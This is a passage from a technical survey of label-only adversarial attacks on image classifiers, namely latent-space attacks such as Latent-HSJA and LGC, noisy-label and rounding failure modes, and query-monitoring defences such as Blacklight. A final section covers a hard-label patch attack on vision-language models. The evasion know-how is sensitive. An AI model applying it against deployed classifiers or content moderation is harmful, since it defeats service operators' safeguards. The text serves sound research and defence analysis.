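GuidedRay's 40.2% also depends on a generous limit, an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2, which allows each pixel to change by up to 51 grey levels. People can easily see such changes. Most of its failures seem to occur before refinement starts, since it found a usable direction for only 42% of images even with 10,000 queries.

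The most direct way to reduce queries is to start from a better image. GuidedRay's success rate rose to 77.4% when it had 30 photographs of the target class instead of one. Reza and colleagues tried 50 target photographs and kept the one whose first boundary point was closest to the original. This took roughly 110 extra queries and cut the starting distance from about 85 to below 55. HopSkipJump could use the same method. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) uses the edges in the target photograph to move it closer to the original while keeping its label. The paper reports nearly 70% fewer queries than earlier methods at low budgets. The resulting image can also serve as the starting image for attacks such as CGBA-H.

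## Measuring distance in a latent space instead of in pixels

The attacks in the previous section need fewer queries, but they still minimise a pixel norm, so partway through a targeted run the picture is a cat with traces of a fish. A different approach applies HopSkipJump's loop to the latent code of a generative model instead of to pixels.

A generative model's decoder turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. The set of possible codes is the latent space. After training, most codes decode to something that resembles the training pictures. An encoder does the reverse, finding a code for a given picture. Averaging the pixels of two face photographs produces what looks like a double exposure, but averaging their codes and decoding the result usually produces a single face with features between the two. An attack that changes the code can therefore move far from the original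 picture and still submit one that looks natural.

### Latent-HSJA

Na and colleagues introduced the first attack of this kind, Latent-HSJA, in 2022. It solves

minimise ‖w − w*‖₂ subject to φ(G(w)) = +1

where G is the decoder, w* is the code of the original photograph and w is the code that the attack changes. For faces, it works as follows:

1. Encode the original face and a photograph of someone with the target label.
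2. Start from the code of the target photograph.
3. Run HopSkipJump's loop on the codes. The binary search blends two codes, and the probes are tiny random changes to a code.
4. Decode every code into a picture before submitting it.

The decoder is StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces. Its latent code has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers, far fewer than the 196,608 in the 256 × 256 pictures that the attacked classifiers take. By the cosine formula, 100 probes give an expected cosine of about 0.08 in the latent space and 0.02 in pixel space.

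The attack needs an encoder that preserves the label, meaning that the classifier gives the decoded face the same label as the photograph. Fitting a code to each photograph by gradient descent proved unsuitable because such a code can overfit, reproducing the photograph but responding badly to later changes. Na and colleagues instead used pSp, a network trained to produce codes directly.

They compared the attack with ordinary HopSkipJump on the gender and identity classifiers described earlier. The table gives LPIPS, where lower means more alike.

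| Queries | Gender, Latent-HSJA | Gender, HopSkipJump | Identity, Latent-HSJA | Identity, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.066 | 0.484 | 0.164 | 0.313 |
| 5,000 | 0.039 | 0.122 | 0.061 | 0.132 |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| 20,000 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.049 | 0.029 |

Latent-HSJA scores about as well on gender classification after 500 queries as the ordinary attack does after 10,000. With the published settings, 500 queries allow only three iterations in this latent space, so most of the early lead probably comes from blending latent codes instead of pixels, and less from better gradient estimates.

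Latent-HSJA loses its lead by 20,000 queries, when the two attacks are level on gender and the ordinary attack is clearly ahead on identity. The ordinary attack leads even sooner on SIM, the face-similarity score. At 10,000 queries it scores 0.840 against 0.824 on gender and 0.821 against 0.811 on identity. Latent-HSJA's SIM on gender rises only from 0.817 to 0.828 after 3,000 queries. A likely reason is that a face generator can't produce the faint noise that fools a classifier at a very small distance, so its closest adversarial face is farther from the original image. QEBA's smaller subspaces involve the same trade-off. Na and colleagues suggest starting with Latent-HSJA and finishing with a norm-based attack.

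They also tested Clarifai's commercial celebrity recognition service, which distinguishes more than 10,000 people, with the company's permission. Attacks on five random pairs of celebrities, using about 20,000 queries each, gave an average LPIPS of 0.125 and SIM of 0.694, both much worse than on their own identity classifier. At the price they quote, $0.001 per query, each attack cost about $20.

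An attacker may not need a photograph of the target person. Na and colleagues submitted random faces from a generator trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs as the classifier. The first 1,000 faces covered 242 of the 307 identities, and 80,000 covered all of them. An attack can start from such a face, but the face isn't an adversarial example, since it may really resemble the person.

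### What the scores leave out

The comparison in the table favours Latent-HSJA because Na and colleagues measured the ordinary attack against the original photograph, but Latent-HSJA against G(w*), the face that the decoder produces from the photograph's code w*. Encoding and decoding lose detail, so G(w*) differs from the photograph. If Latent-HSJA reached w* exactly, it would score a perfect 0 on LPIPS even if G(w*) had different hair or a different background from the photograph.

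They did not measure this encoding error, but a later experiment gives some idea of how large it can be. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* tested Latent-HSJA on ImageNet photographs, with a diffusion model in place of StyleGAN2, and compared the results with the untouched photographs. The average LPIPS was 0.212 after 360 queries and 0.184 after 720. The weakest attack tested with the same diffusion model lowered the classifiers' average accuracy only from 89% to 80%. It still had an LPIPS of 0.077 and changed pixel values by about 15 grey levels on average, and much of that change probably comes from encoding and decoding.

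The same experiment raises doubts about whether intermediate images look natural when the subject isn't a face. After 360 queries, the pictures still showed traces of the starting image, which came from another class. StyleGAN2 was trained only on images of faces, where eyes and mouths appear in similar places, so its codes are probably easier to blend than those of a model that covers all of ImageNet.

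The choice of photographs also makes the attack look more reliable than it is. Na and colleagues tested 100 photographs that kept their label after encoding and decoding, so their reported success rate of 100% applies only to such photographs. They don't say how many others failed this check. The success rate also doesn't measure image quality.

The latent attack produces a plausible face that may not closely resemble either person, whereas the pixel attack leaves two overlapping faces, so a viewer can see that something is off. After 500 queries on the identity classifier, SIM was 0.665, measured against the decoded face rather than the photograph. If the face has drifted towards the target person, the classifier may not be making much of a mistake when it names that person. The same problem arises with the gender classifier, since a woman's face that moves towards a man's code may start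 to look like a man's to people too.

Na and colleagues report that the result was sometimes unacceptable even when the codes were close together, so their assumption that nearby codes decode to similar-looking faces doesn't always hold. They call for a better measure.

### Adding only the difference

A later attack, Latent Geometric Chords (LGC), removes most of the encoding error with one subtraction. As described by Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, it submits

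x = x* + G(z) − G(z*)

with values clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Here z* is the code of the original photograph x*, and z is the code that the attack changes. Suppose a pixel value is 0.40 in the photograph, the decoder reproduces it as 0.46, and after the change to the code it is 0.48. Latent-HSJA would submit 0.48. LGC adds only the difference of 0.02 and submits 0.42. If z equals z*, it submits the exact photograph. Without the subtraction, the pictures in Khine and colleagues' tests were blurred and had distorted colours.

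LGC chooses z by running CGBA's semicircular search in the latent space. No step increases the distance between the codes, but the pixel distance may still rise because the decoder is not linear. Khine and colleagues designed a variant for targeted attacks, LGC-H, which uses CGBA-H's search. However, plain LGC reached smaller average distances in all their targeted tests with the main autoencoder.

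That autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce pictures, has the structure of VGG16 and was trained on ImageNet. Khine and colleagues also used it on photographs of places and faces without retraining it, whereas Latent-HSJA needs a generator for the kind of picture it attacks. The choice of autoencoder still affects the distance. In targeted attacks on a vision transformer (ViT), the average ℓ2 distance after 10,000 queries was 6.3 with the VGG16 structure and 10.9 with a ResNet-50 structure.

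Khine and colleagues argue that the subtraction also enlarges the search space, from k dimensions, the length of the code, to as many as 2k. Their theorem doesn't support this, because it gives only an upper limit on the dimension of the set of differences between decoded pictures, and an upper limit can't show that a space is large. In an attack on one photograph, z* is also fixed, so the possible changes are a shifted copy of the decoder's outputs, which has at most k dimensions.

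### Results at 5,000 queries

The table shows results on ImageNet after 5,000 queries. Each cell gives the average ℓ2 distance, followed by the average LPIPS in brackets.

| Network and task | HopSkipJump | CGBA-H | LGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 8.6 (0.147) | 14.2 (0.221) | 2.8 (0.017) |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 37.0 (0.424) | 60.1 (0.468) | 24.3 (0.144) |
| ViT, untargeted | 7.5 (0.132) | 3.1 (0.044) | 3.9 (0.015) |
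| ViT, targeted | 20.7 (0.297) | 21.7 (0.258) | 12.0 (0.058) |
| Adversarially trained ViT, untargeted | 13.9 (0.240) | 3.8 (0.079) | 3.8 (0.012) |
| Adversarially trained ViT, targeted | 53.8 (0.572) | 32.9 (0.408) | 24.1 (0.140) |

LGC has the lowest LPIPS in every row. According to the paper's summary, it achieves an SSIM above 0.99 and an LPIPS below 0.01 at this budget. In the untargeted tests on ImageNet and on photographs of places, LGC reaches that SSIM, but its LPIPS is between 0.010 and 0.019. In the targeted tests on the same datasets, its LPIPS is between 0.058 and 0.144.

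CGBA-H did surprisingly badly on the ResNet-50. Its median distance in targeted attacks was 60.4 after 5,000 queries, whereas Reza and colleagues, who designed it, measured 21.8 on the same type of network. Both papers report nearly the same median for HopSkipJump, 34.5 and 34.6, so different images are unlikely to explain the gap. LGC's median was 22.2, about the same as the original result for CGBA-H. The LGC paper's headline claim of a sixfold smaller change is relative to plain CGBA, which did even worse than HopSkipJump in these tests. After 10,000 queries, the distance was 12.8 with LGC and 21.6 with HopSkipJump.

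The untargeted test on the ordinary ViT is more informative because CGBA-H worked well there. CGBA-H made the smaller change by ℓ2, but its LPIPS was about three times LGC's. This is the best evidence that LGC's changes are less visible for their size, and that its low LPIPS scores aren't only due to a weak competitor. But Khine and colleagues did not test their images on people.

Adversarial training protected the ViT much more against LGC's targeted attacks than against its untargeted ones. After 10,000 queries, untargeted attacks needed an ℓ2 distance of 3.3 on the adversarially trained ViT and 3.1 on the ordinary one. Targeted attacks needed 17.1 on the adversarially trained ViT, almost three times the 6.3 needed on the ordinary one. CGBA-H again needed a smaller average distance than LGC in untargeted attacks on the adversarially trained ViT, at 2.8 after 10,000 queries.

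#### The comparison on faces

Khine and colleagues also compare LGC with Latent-HSJA and HopSkipJump on faces. After 5,000 queries on an identity classifier, LGC had an LPIPS of 0.007, compared with 0.061 for Latent-HSJA and 0.132 for HopSkipJump. On gender, the scores were 0.014, 0.039 and 0.122, in the same order.

The figures for the two older attacks are identical to those in the 2022 paper, so they almost certainly come from there rather than from new runs. The attacks may therefore have been tested on different classifiers and photographs. The 2022 figures for Latent-HSJA also leave out the encoding error. LGC has no such error, so the omission makes LGC look worse by comparison.

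The SIM scores are harder to compare. Na and colleagues computed SIM with a face-recognition network, but Khine and colleagues call it "Structural Similarity", which is a different measure. LGC's score of 0.9999 after 10,000 queries may therefore not be on the same scale as Latent-HSJA's 0.811. Khine and colleagues are wrong to say that LGC does better at every query budget, because after 1,000 queries on gender its LPIPS was 0.111, about twice Latent-HSJA's 0.052.

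#### Does it need only labels?

The start of a targeted run may break the label-only rule. If LGC encoded the fish photograph unchanged, the first picture would be the decoded fish plus the fine detail that the autoencoder had lost from the cat. The attack therefore subtracts this detail from the fish photograph before encoding it. Sometimes the resulting picture still isn't labelled "fish", so the attack adjusts the code with up to 50 steps of gradient descent, which requires a classifier's gradient.

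Khine and colleagues don't say which classifier they used or how often this happened. If they used the attacked classifier, the attack had full access to the model in those runs. If they used a substitute, the attacker needs a second network, and the attacked classifier might still reject the starting image. The untargeted results don't depend on this step, because those runs start in a random direction in the latent space.

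### Other attacks with a diffusion model

Few attacks combine a generative model with label-only access. In *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, Wang and Cullina (2026) present one such attack, AdvDiffEdit, as a way to generate and edit images from accept-or-reject answers alone. They note that most earlier attacks with diffusion models assume access to the full model or at least to its scores.

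Access to scores made a large difference in the diffusion experiment described above. With 720 queries per image, the best score-based attack cut a ResNet-50's accuracy to 10.3%, while Latent-HSJA left it at 39.4%. The score-based attack also stayed closer to the photographs, with an average LPIPS of 0.107 against 0.184. One reason is that it can start from the original image, while Latent-HSJA has to start in another class and move back toward the original. The 8-bit rounding problem described earlier for Latent-HSJA also widened the accuracy gap.

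Running the decoder also takes time. On the same graphics card, Latent-HSJA took 51 seconds for 360 queries and 95 seconds for 720. At that rate, 20,000 queries would take about 40 minutes per image, even if the attacked service answered instantly.

### What "unrestricted" leaves open

Researchers call the results of such attacks unrestricted adversarial examples. "Unrestricted" means only that no pixel norm limits the change, and other limits often remain. For example, the attack in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) may change the mean and spread of a network's internal features only by a fixed factor. Liu and colleagues look for the smallest factor that works for each image.

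With a pixel norm, the test of success is crude but clear, since the label must be wrong and the distance below ε. Without one, each paper needs its own test. Khine and colleagues require an SSIM of at least 0.99 for most untargeted attacks but 0.95 on the adversarially trained network. For most targeted attacks they accept an SSIM of 0.75 or an LPIPS of 0.3, although they raise the SSIM requirement to 0.90 when comparing autoencoders. An LPIPS of 0.3 is a loose limit, higher than the average in *RAID* for changes of up to 16 grey levels per value. Success rates under different SSIM or LPIPS limits are no more comparable than success rates at different values of ε.

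*SCOOTER* proposes a definition based on people. An altered image counts as an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

- People most often give it the same label as the original.
- The classifier, which labelled the original correctly, gives it a different label.
- People's average rating of how modified it looks differs by at most a chosen tolerance from their rating of genuine images from the same source.

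For the third condition, *SCOOTER* uses an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the difference between altered and genuine images is smaller than the tolerance. Finding no difference is not enough, because a small study may have had too few participants to detect one.

In its study, 346 people rated single images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and the tolerance was 0.2. None of the six attacks passed. The highest-rated one averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for genuine images, and fooled the classifier on only 8% of the images. The attack that fooled the classifier most often, on 92%, had the lowest rating, −1.69, yet a combined score from eight automated measures ranked it first. Neither Latent-HSJA nor LGC was among the six, but the results are a reason not to rely on automated scores alone. The paper lists Latent-HSJA among the attacks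 that researchers have judged only by such scores.

Even this definition doesn't fully settle the case of faces. Participants in the study rated each image without seeing the original, which tests whether an image looks genuine but not whether it still shows the same thing. The first condition is meant to cover that, but with an identity classifier, a viewer who doesn't know the 307 celebrities can't name the person in either picture. A fair test of Latent-HSJA would show people the original photograph next to the final image and ask whether both show the same person.

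## Conditions under which the attack fails

HopSkipJump's loop works only if the classifier always gives the same image the same label, receives each image exactly as the attacker made it, and answers thousands of near-identical queries. The attacker must also be able to blend inputs, and each answer must clearly count as success or failure. Attacks in a latent space have the same requirements because they change what HopSkipJump minimises but keep its loop.

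### Noisy labels

The label for the same image can vary because a service switches between models or because a defender deliberately adds randomness. This disrupts binary search, since each answer permanently discards half of the remaining interval. Suppose the label changes from "cat" to "fish" at α = 0.6. The first query, at 0.5, should return "cat". If it wrongly returns "fish", the search continues between 0 and 0.5, where every image is a cat, and ends at 0.5. The attack then treats an image well inside the cat region as its boundary point, and the probes around it give no information about the gradient. Similarly, a wrong "cat" can make the search end too deep in the fish region.

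Each binary search on an ImageNet image takes 26 queries. If each returned label has a 5% chance of being wrong, 74% of searches contain at least one error. An error in the last few queries has little effect, but an earlier one leaves the point too far from the boundary for probes of the published size to work.

The gradient estimate is much less sensitive to randomly reversed answers. If the classifier reverses a share ν of its answers at random, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula implies that the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2ν)² times as many probes to get an equally accurate estimate. That is 1.23 times as many when 5% of answers are reversed and 1.56 times as many at 10%.

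Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump was unstable against region-based classification, whose random votes are almost tied near the boundary. They stabilized it by raising the search threshold θ to 0.01. On MNIST, the published ℓ2 threshold is about 0.00005, so the new search was about 220 times coarser and took 7 queries instead of 15. The search stopped before reaching the images with the closest votes. The attack still converged slightly more slowly than on ordinary models.

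#### PopSkipJump

PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with one that expects errors. It assumes that the probability of the label "cat" follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images:

probability of "cat" = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(s(z − α))

Here σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, z is the position of the boundary, s is the steepness of the curve, and ε is the share of wrong answers even far from the boundary. The attack starts by treating all values of z, s and ε as equally likely. It queries the point whose answer should reveal most about them, updates their probabilities, and repeats. It stops when further search queries would equal or outnumber the probes they save. It then uses the estimated noise to calculate how many probes it needs to match HopSkipJump's accuracy on a noise-free classifier.

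The table shows median ℓ2 distances, divided by √d, on MNIST when the classifier changed some of its labels at random.

| Labels changed | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.013 |

When one label in twenty was wrong, HopSkipJump's adversarial examples were nearly four times as far from the original images. Making each query three times reduced the distance, but took more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump. The ratios are more reliable than the distances, because Chen and colleagues' median for MNIST would be about 0.05 on this scale. The table may also make HopSkipJump look better than it was, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the true scores to move each result onto the boundary before measuring, so an image that had returned to its original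 class did not count as a failure.

The PopSkipJump paper also tests defences that randomly switch off parts of the network, add noise to the input, or crop and resize it. PopSkipJump's adversarial images were about as close to the originals as those HopSkipJump found on the same networks without a defence, so the paper concludes that these defences offer almost no extra robustness. That conclusion holds for distance, but at high noise levels an attack could take a million queries, so random answers still help a service that limits how many queries it accepts.

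Part of the improvement comes from longer probes. PopSkipJump sets the probe length to √d/100 times the current distance, which is 28% of that distance on MNIST and 55% on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues' rule for matching probe length to the search threshold θ gives the same length when θ is 0.01. On ImageNet, the formula would make the probes almost four times as long as the distance, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested only the two smaller image sizes.

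### Rounding to whole grey levels

Ordinary image files store only whole grey levels. At an ℓ2 distance of 40 on ImageNet, a probe of the published size typically changes each channel by only about 1/5,700 of a level. If the boundary image already consists of whole levels, rounding erases every probe, and the whole batch returns the same label. Otherwise, the probe changes how a few channels round, on average 21 of the 150,528, because their values lie almost exactly halfway between two levels. Each of these channels changes by a full level, thousands of times more than the attack intended, and the rest do not change. The label then carries almost no information about the direction that the attack drew. These figures are calculated, not measured.

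Chen and colleagues tested rounding to one bit per pixel, in the random forest described earlier, but not to eight bits. HopSkipJump fooled that model by finding which pixel was at its threshold, so rounding does not always stop the attack. Finding one threshold crossing at a time would be much slower on an ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 channels with 255 thresholds each, than on an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels with one threshold each.

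Longer probes avoid most of the rounding problem. A probe of length 1.5 typically changes each channel by one grey level, and at a distance of 40 this length is only 4% of the distance. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' noise-free tests suggest that probes of this relative length lose little accuracy, at least on small images. Holistic AI's setting, 1% of the distance, would typically change each channel by only a quarter of a level at the same distance, and rounding would remove that change from most channels.

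Longer probes stop helping late in a run. HopSkipJump's median distance from the original image in untargeted ImageNet attacks is 0.84 after 20,000 queries, so a probe of length 1.5 would be longer than that distance. Rounding an image at that point moves it by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.44, about half the total alteration. An attacker who runs the attack on unrounded images and rounds only the final one when saving it may therefore find that it is classified as "cat" again, as happened to many of Latent-HSJA's examples.

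### An "unknown" answer

All label-only attacks of this kind need the classifier's labels for images close to the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues suggest that a defender could withhold these labels by limiting queries near the boundary or by adding an "unknown" class for images that the classifier isn't confident about, but they tested neither idea.

The "unknown" class is probably a weak defence against targeted attacks. It puts a band of "unknown" images between the cats and the fish, but the binary search can still find the edge where "unknown" changes to "fish". Probes around that edge get two different answers, so the loop works as before, though the attack has to move farther from the original image.

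The attack has to move an image farther if the service answers "unknown" when its confidence is low. Suppose there are only two classes, cat and fish, the classifier is 99.99% sure that the original image is a cat, and the log-odds change at a steady rate as the image moves toward a fish. Without the "unknown" answer, the attack stops where the classifier is 50% sure of each class. If the service answers "unknown" whenever its confidence is below 90%, the attack must move the image 24% farther to get the label "fish". With a limit of 99%, it must move the image 50% farther.

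If "unknown" counts as a success, the new class makes an untargeted attack easier, because a smaller change is enough to stop the classifier from answering "cat". In the same example, a limit of 90% shortens the distance by 24%. Morimoto and colleagues describe a case where a refusal is itself harmful. A self-driving car that discards an altered stop sign will not stop, and a car that stops whenever it detects an altered sign may stop in the wrong place.

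Limiting queries near the decision boundary should work better, since the later steps of the binary search and all of the probes take place there. The service can recognise these queries from the model's scores. But ordinary users also send ambiguous pictures, so a defender needs some other sign of an attack.

### Monitoring the queries

Similarity between queries is one sign of the attack. In the first 1,000 queries of an ImageNet run, HopSkipJump sends about 840 probes in five batches, and the images in each batch look identical to a person. With the published settings, between 16% and 50% of the probes get the unwanted label. If that label were "prohibited" on a website that screens uploads, the site would flag 130 to 420 copies of what look like a few pictures.

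Some early detectors watched each account separately. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, instead compare each incoming image with all earlier ones, whichever account sent them. Comparing the pixels directly is too slow, as checking one ImageNet-sized picture against a million others took 23 minutes. Blacklight therefore computes a short fingerprint for each picture:

1. Add a secret random pattern to the pixel values and round the result coarsely.
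2. Write all the values in one long row and cut it into overlapping runs of 20 values, or 50 for MNIST and ImageNet.
3. Turn each run into a number with a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
4. Sort the numbers and keep the top 50.

Blacklight computes a fingerprint, a set of numbers, from a rounded copy of each image, while the classifier receives the unrounded image. It rejects a query if more than 25 of these numbers match the fingerprint of any earlier image. HopSkipJump's probes change the image so little that rounding removes nearly all of the changes, so the images in a batch have almost the same fingerprint.

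The table shows the results for HopSkipJump. Li and colleagues let each attack run for up to 100,000 queries.

| Images | Success without Blacklight | Average queries without Blacklight | Average queries before detection | Share of queries detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 59% | 9,924 | 6 | 98.1% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 95% | 10,392 | 5 | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 1,205 | 7 | 97.1% |
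| ImageNet | 99% | 12,402 | 7 | 98.7% |

When the Blacklight defence rejected the queries it detected, none of the attacks succeeded. Blacklight detects HopSkipJump after about seven queries, probably during the first binary search and before the attack sends any probes. Each step of that search halves the difference between successive blends, so if the two photographs differ by 100 grey levels, the difference falls below one level after seven halvings.

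False alarms were rare in these tests, at less than 0.1% of ordinary images. On Flickr photographs, after Li and colleagues had removed exact duplicates, the rate ranged from 0.03% for pictures of flies to 1.01% for pictures of snails. Li and colleagues cite 300 million images a day for Facebook's content moderation, where a 0.1% rate would mean 300,000 wrong rejections a day. Partly for this reason, Blacklight rejects single queries instead of banning accounts.

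*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers who adapt to the detector have since weakened Blacklight and similar systems. It proposes a defence that examines a whole series of queries, linking each new image to the most similar earlier ones to build a graph. HopSkipJump's queries form a tree in this graph, because each batch of probes fans out from one point and the next batch starts a little farther on. Ordinary uploads form scattered clusters. A quick statistical check clears most ordinary queries, and a graph neural network judges the rest.

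Adaptive attacks succeeded 4% of the time against this defence, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA, another detector. The defence's false alarm rate was 0.04%. The adaptive strategies tested predate the defence, so attackers who design new ones for it may do better.

### Tables instead of pictures

Many classifiers work on tabular data, such as loan applications with columns for age, income and marital status. Such a classifier still returns a clear label, so φ causes no difficulty. Blending and random probes are a problem, however, because there is no value halfway between "married" and "single". If a program stores the two as 0 and 1, HopSkipJump may return an application with a marital status of 0.37, and rounding that to 0 or 1 can change the label back. A plain norm also makes little sense when one column is in years and another in dollars.

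*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea of a boundary search but replaces most of the rest of HopSkipJump. Its attack changes one column at a time and allows only valid values. It tends to change columns with high SHAP values, which measure how much each column contributed to the prediction. Once it finds a row that the model mislabels, it bisects towards the boundary. Then it moves single columns back towards their original values, sets categories to the nearest permitted one, and keeps each change that leaves the label wrong.

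It measures distance as

distance² = the sum over all columns of w · (change in the column)²

where the weight w is the size of the column's SHAP value. Changes to influential columns therefore cost more, even though the attack tries those columns first. Kazoom and colleagues report success rates above 90% with few queries per row. SHAP values are not free, though. An attacker who sees only labels has to estimate them with extra queries or from a substitute model, so the cost of a complete attack may be higher.

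### Answers in free text

The success indicator φ has no clear definition for a vision-language model, which answers questions about a picture in sentences. "A cat on a sofa" and "a kitten on a couch" are different strings with nearly the same meaning, but a change from one to the other would count as success under an exact comparison. The attacker has to decide how different an answer must be to count, and this choice determines where the boundary lies.

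*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice with a text encoder that scores the similarity of two answers from 0 to 1. Its attack adds noise to up to four of the 49 patches in a picture. A targeted attack succeeds when the answer's similarity to a chosen text exceeds 0.8, and an untargeted attack succeeds when the answer's similarity to the original answer falls below 0.6.

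Both thresholds are debatable. Ai and colleagues define a targeted success as an exact match with the chosen text, but their algorithm accepts a similarity of 0.8. The models' answers to unaltered pictures had average similarities of 0.37 to 0.52 to the chosen text "Unknown". If unrelated texts score that high, an answer just below 0.6 may still share some of the original meaning.

A probe counts as 1 if it makes the answer more similar to the chosen text than the current picture does, and as 0 otherwise, regardless of these thresholds. The attack therefore treats the similarity as a score and never needs to be at a boundary. Counting failures as 0 instead of −1 also discards their directions, as Boundary Attack does. If half the probes fail, the estimate needs about twice as many probes for the same accuracy. The reported number of queries is also hard to reconcile with the settings. With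 100 rounds of 200 probes, a single patch can take 20,000 queries, but the paper gives a typical total of 100 to 300.

An attacker can restore an unambiguous φ by requiring a yes-or-no answer to a question such as whether the picture shows a fish. If the model picks its words partly at random, the same picture may get different answers on repeated queries, and the attacker again needs a method that handles noisy labels, such as PopSkipJump.
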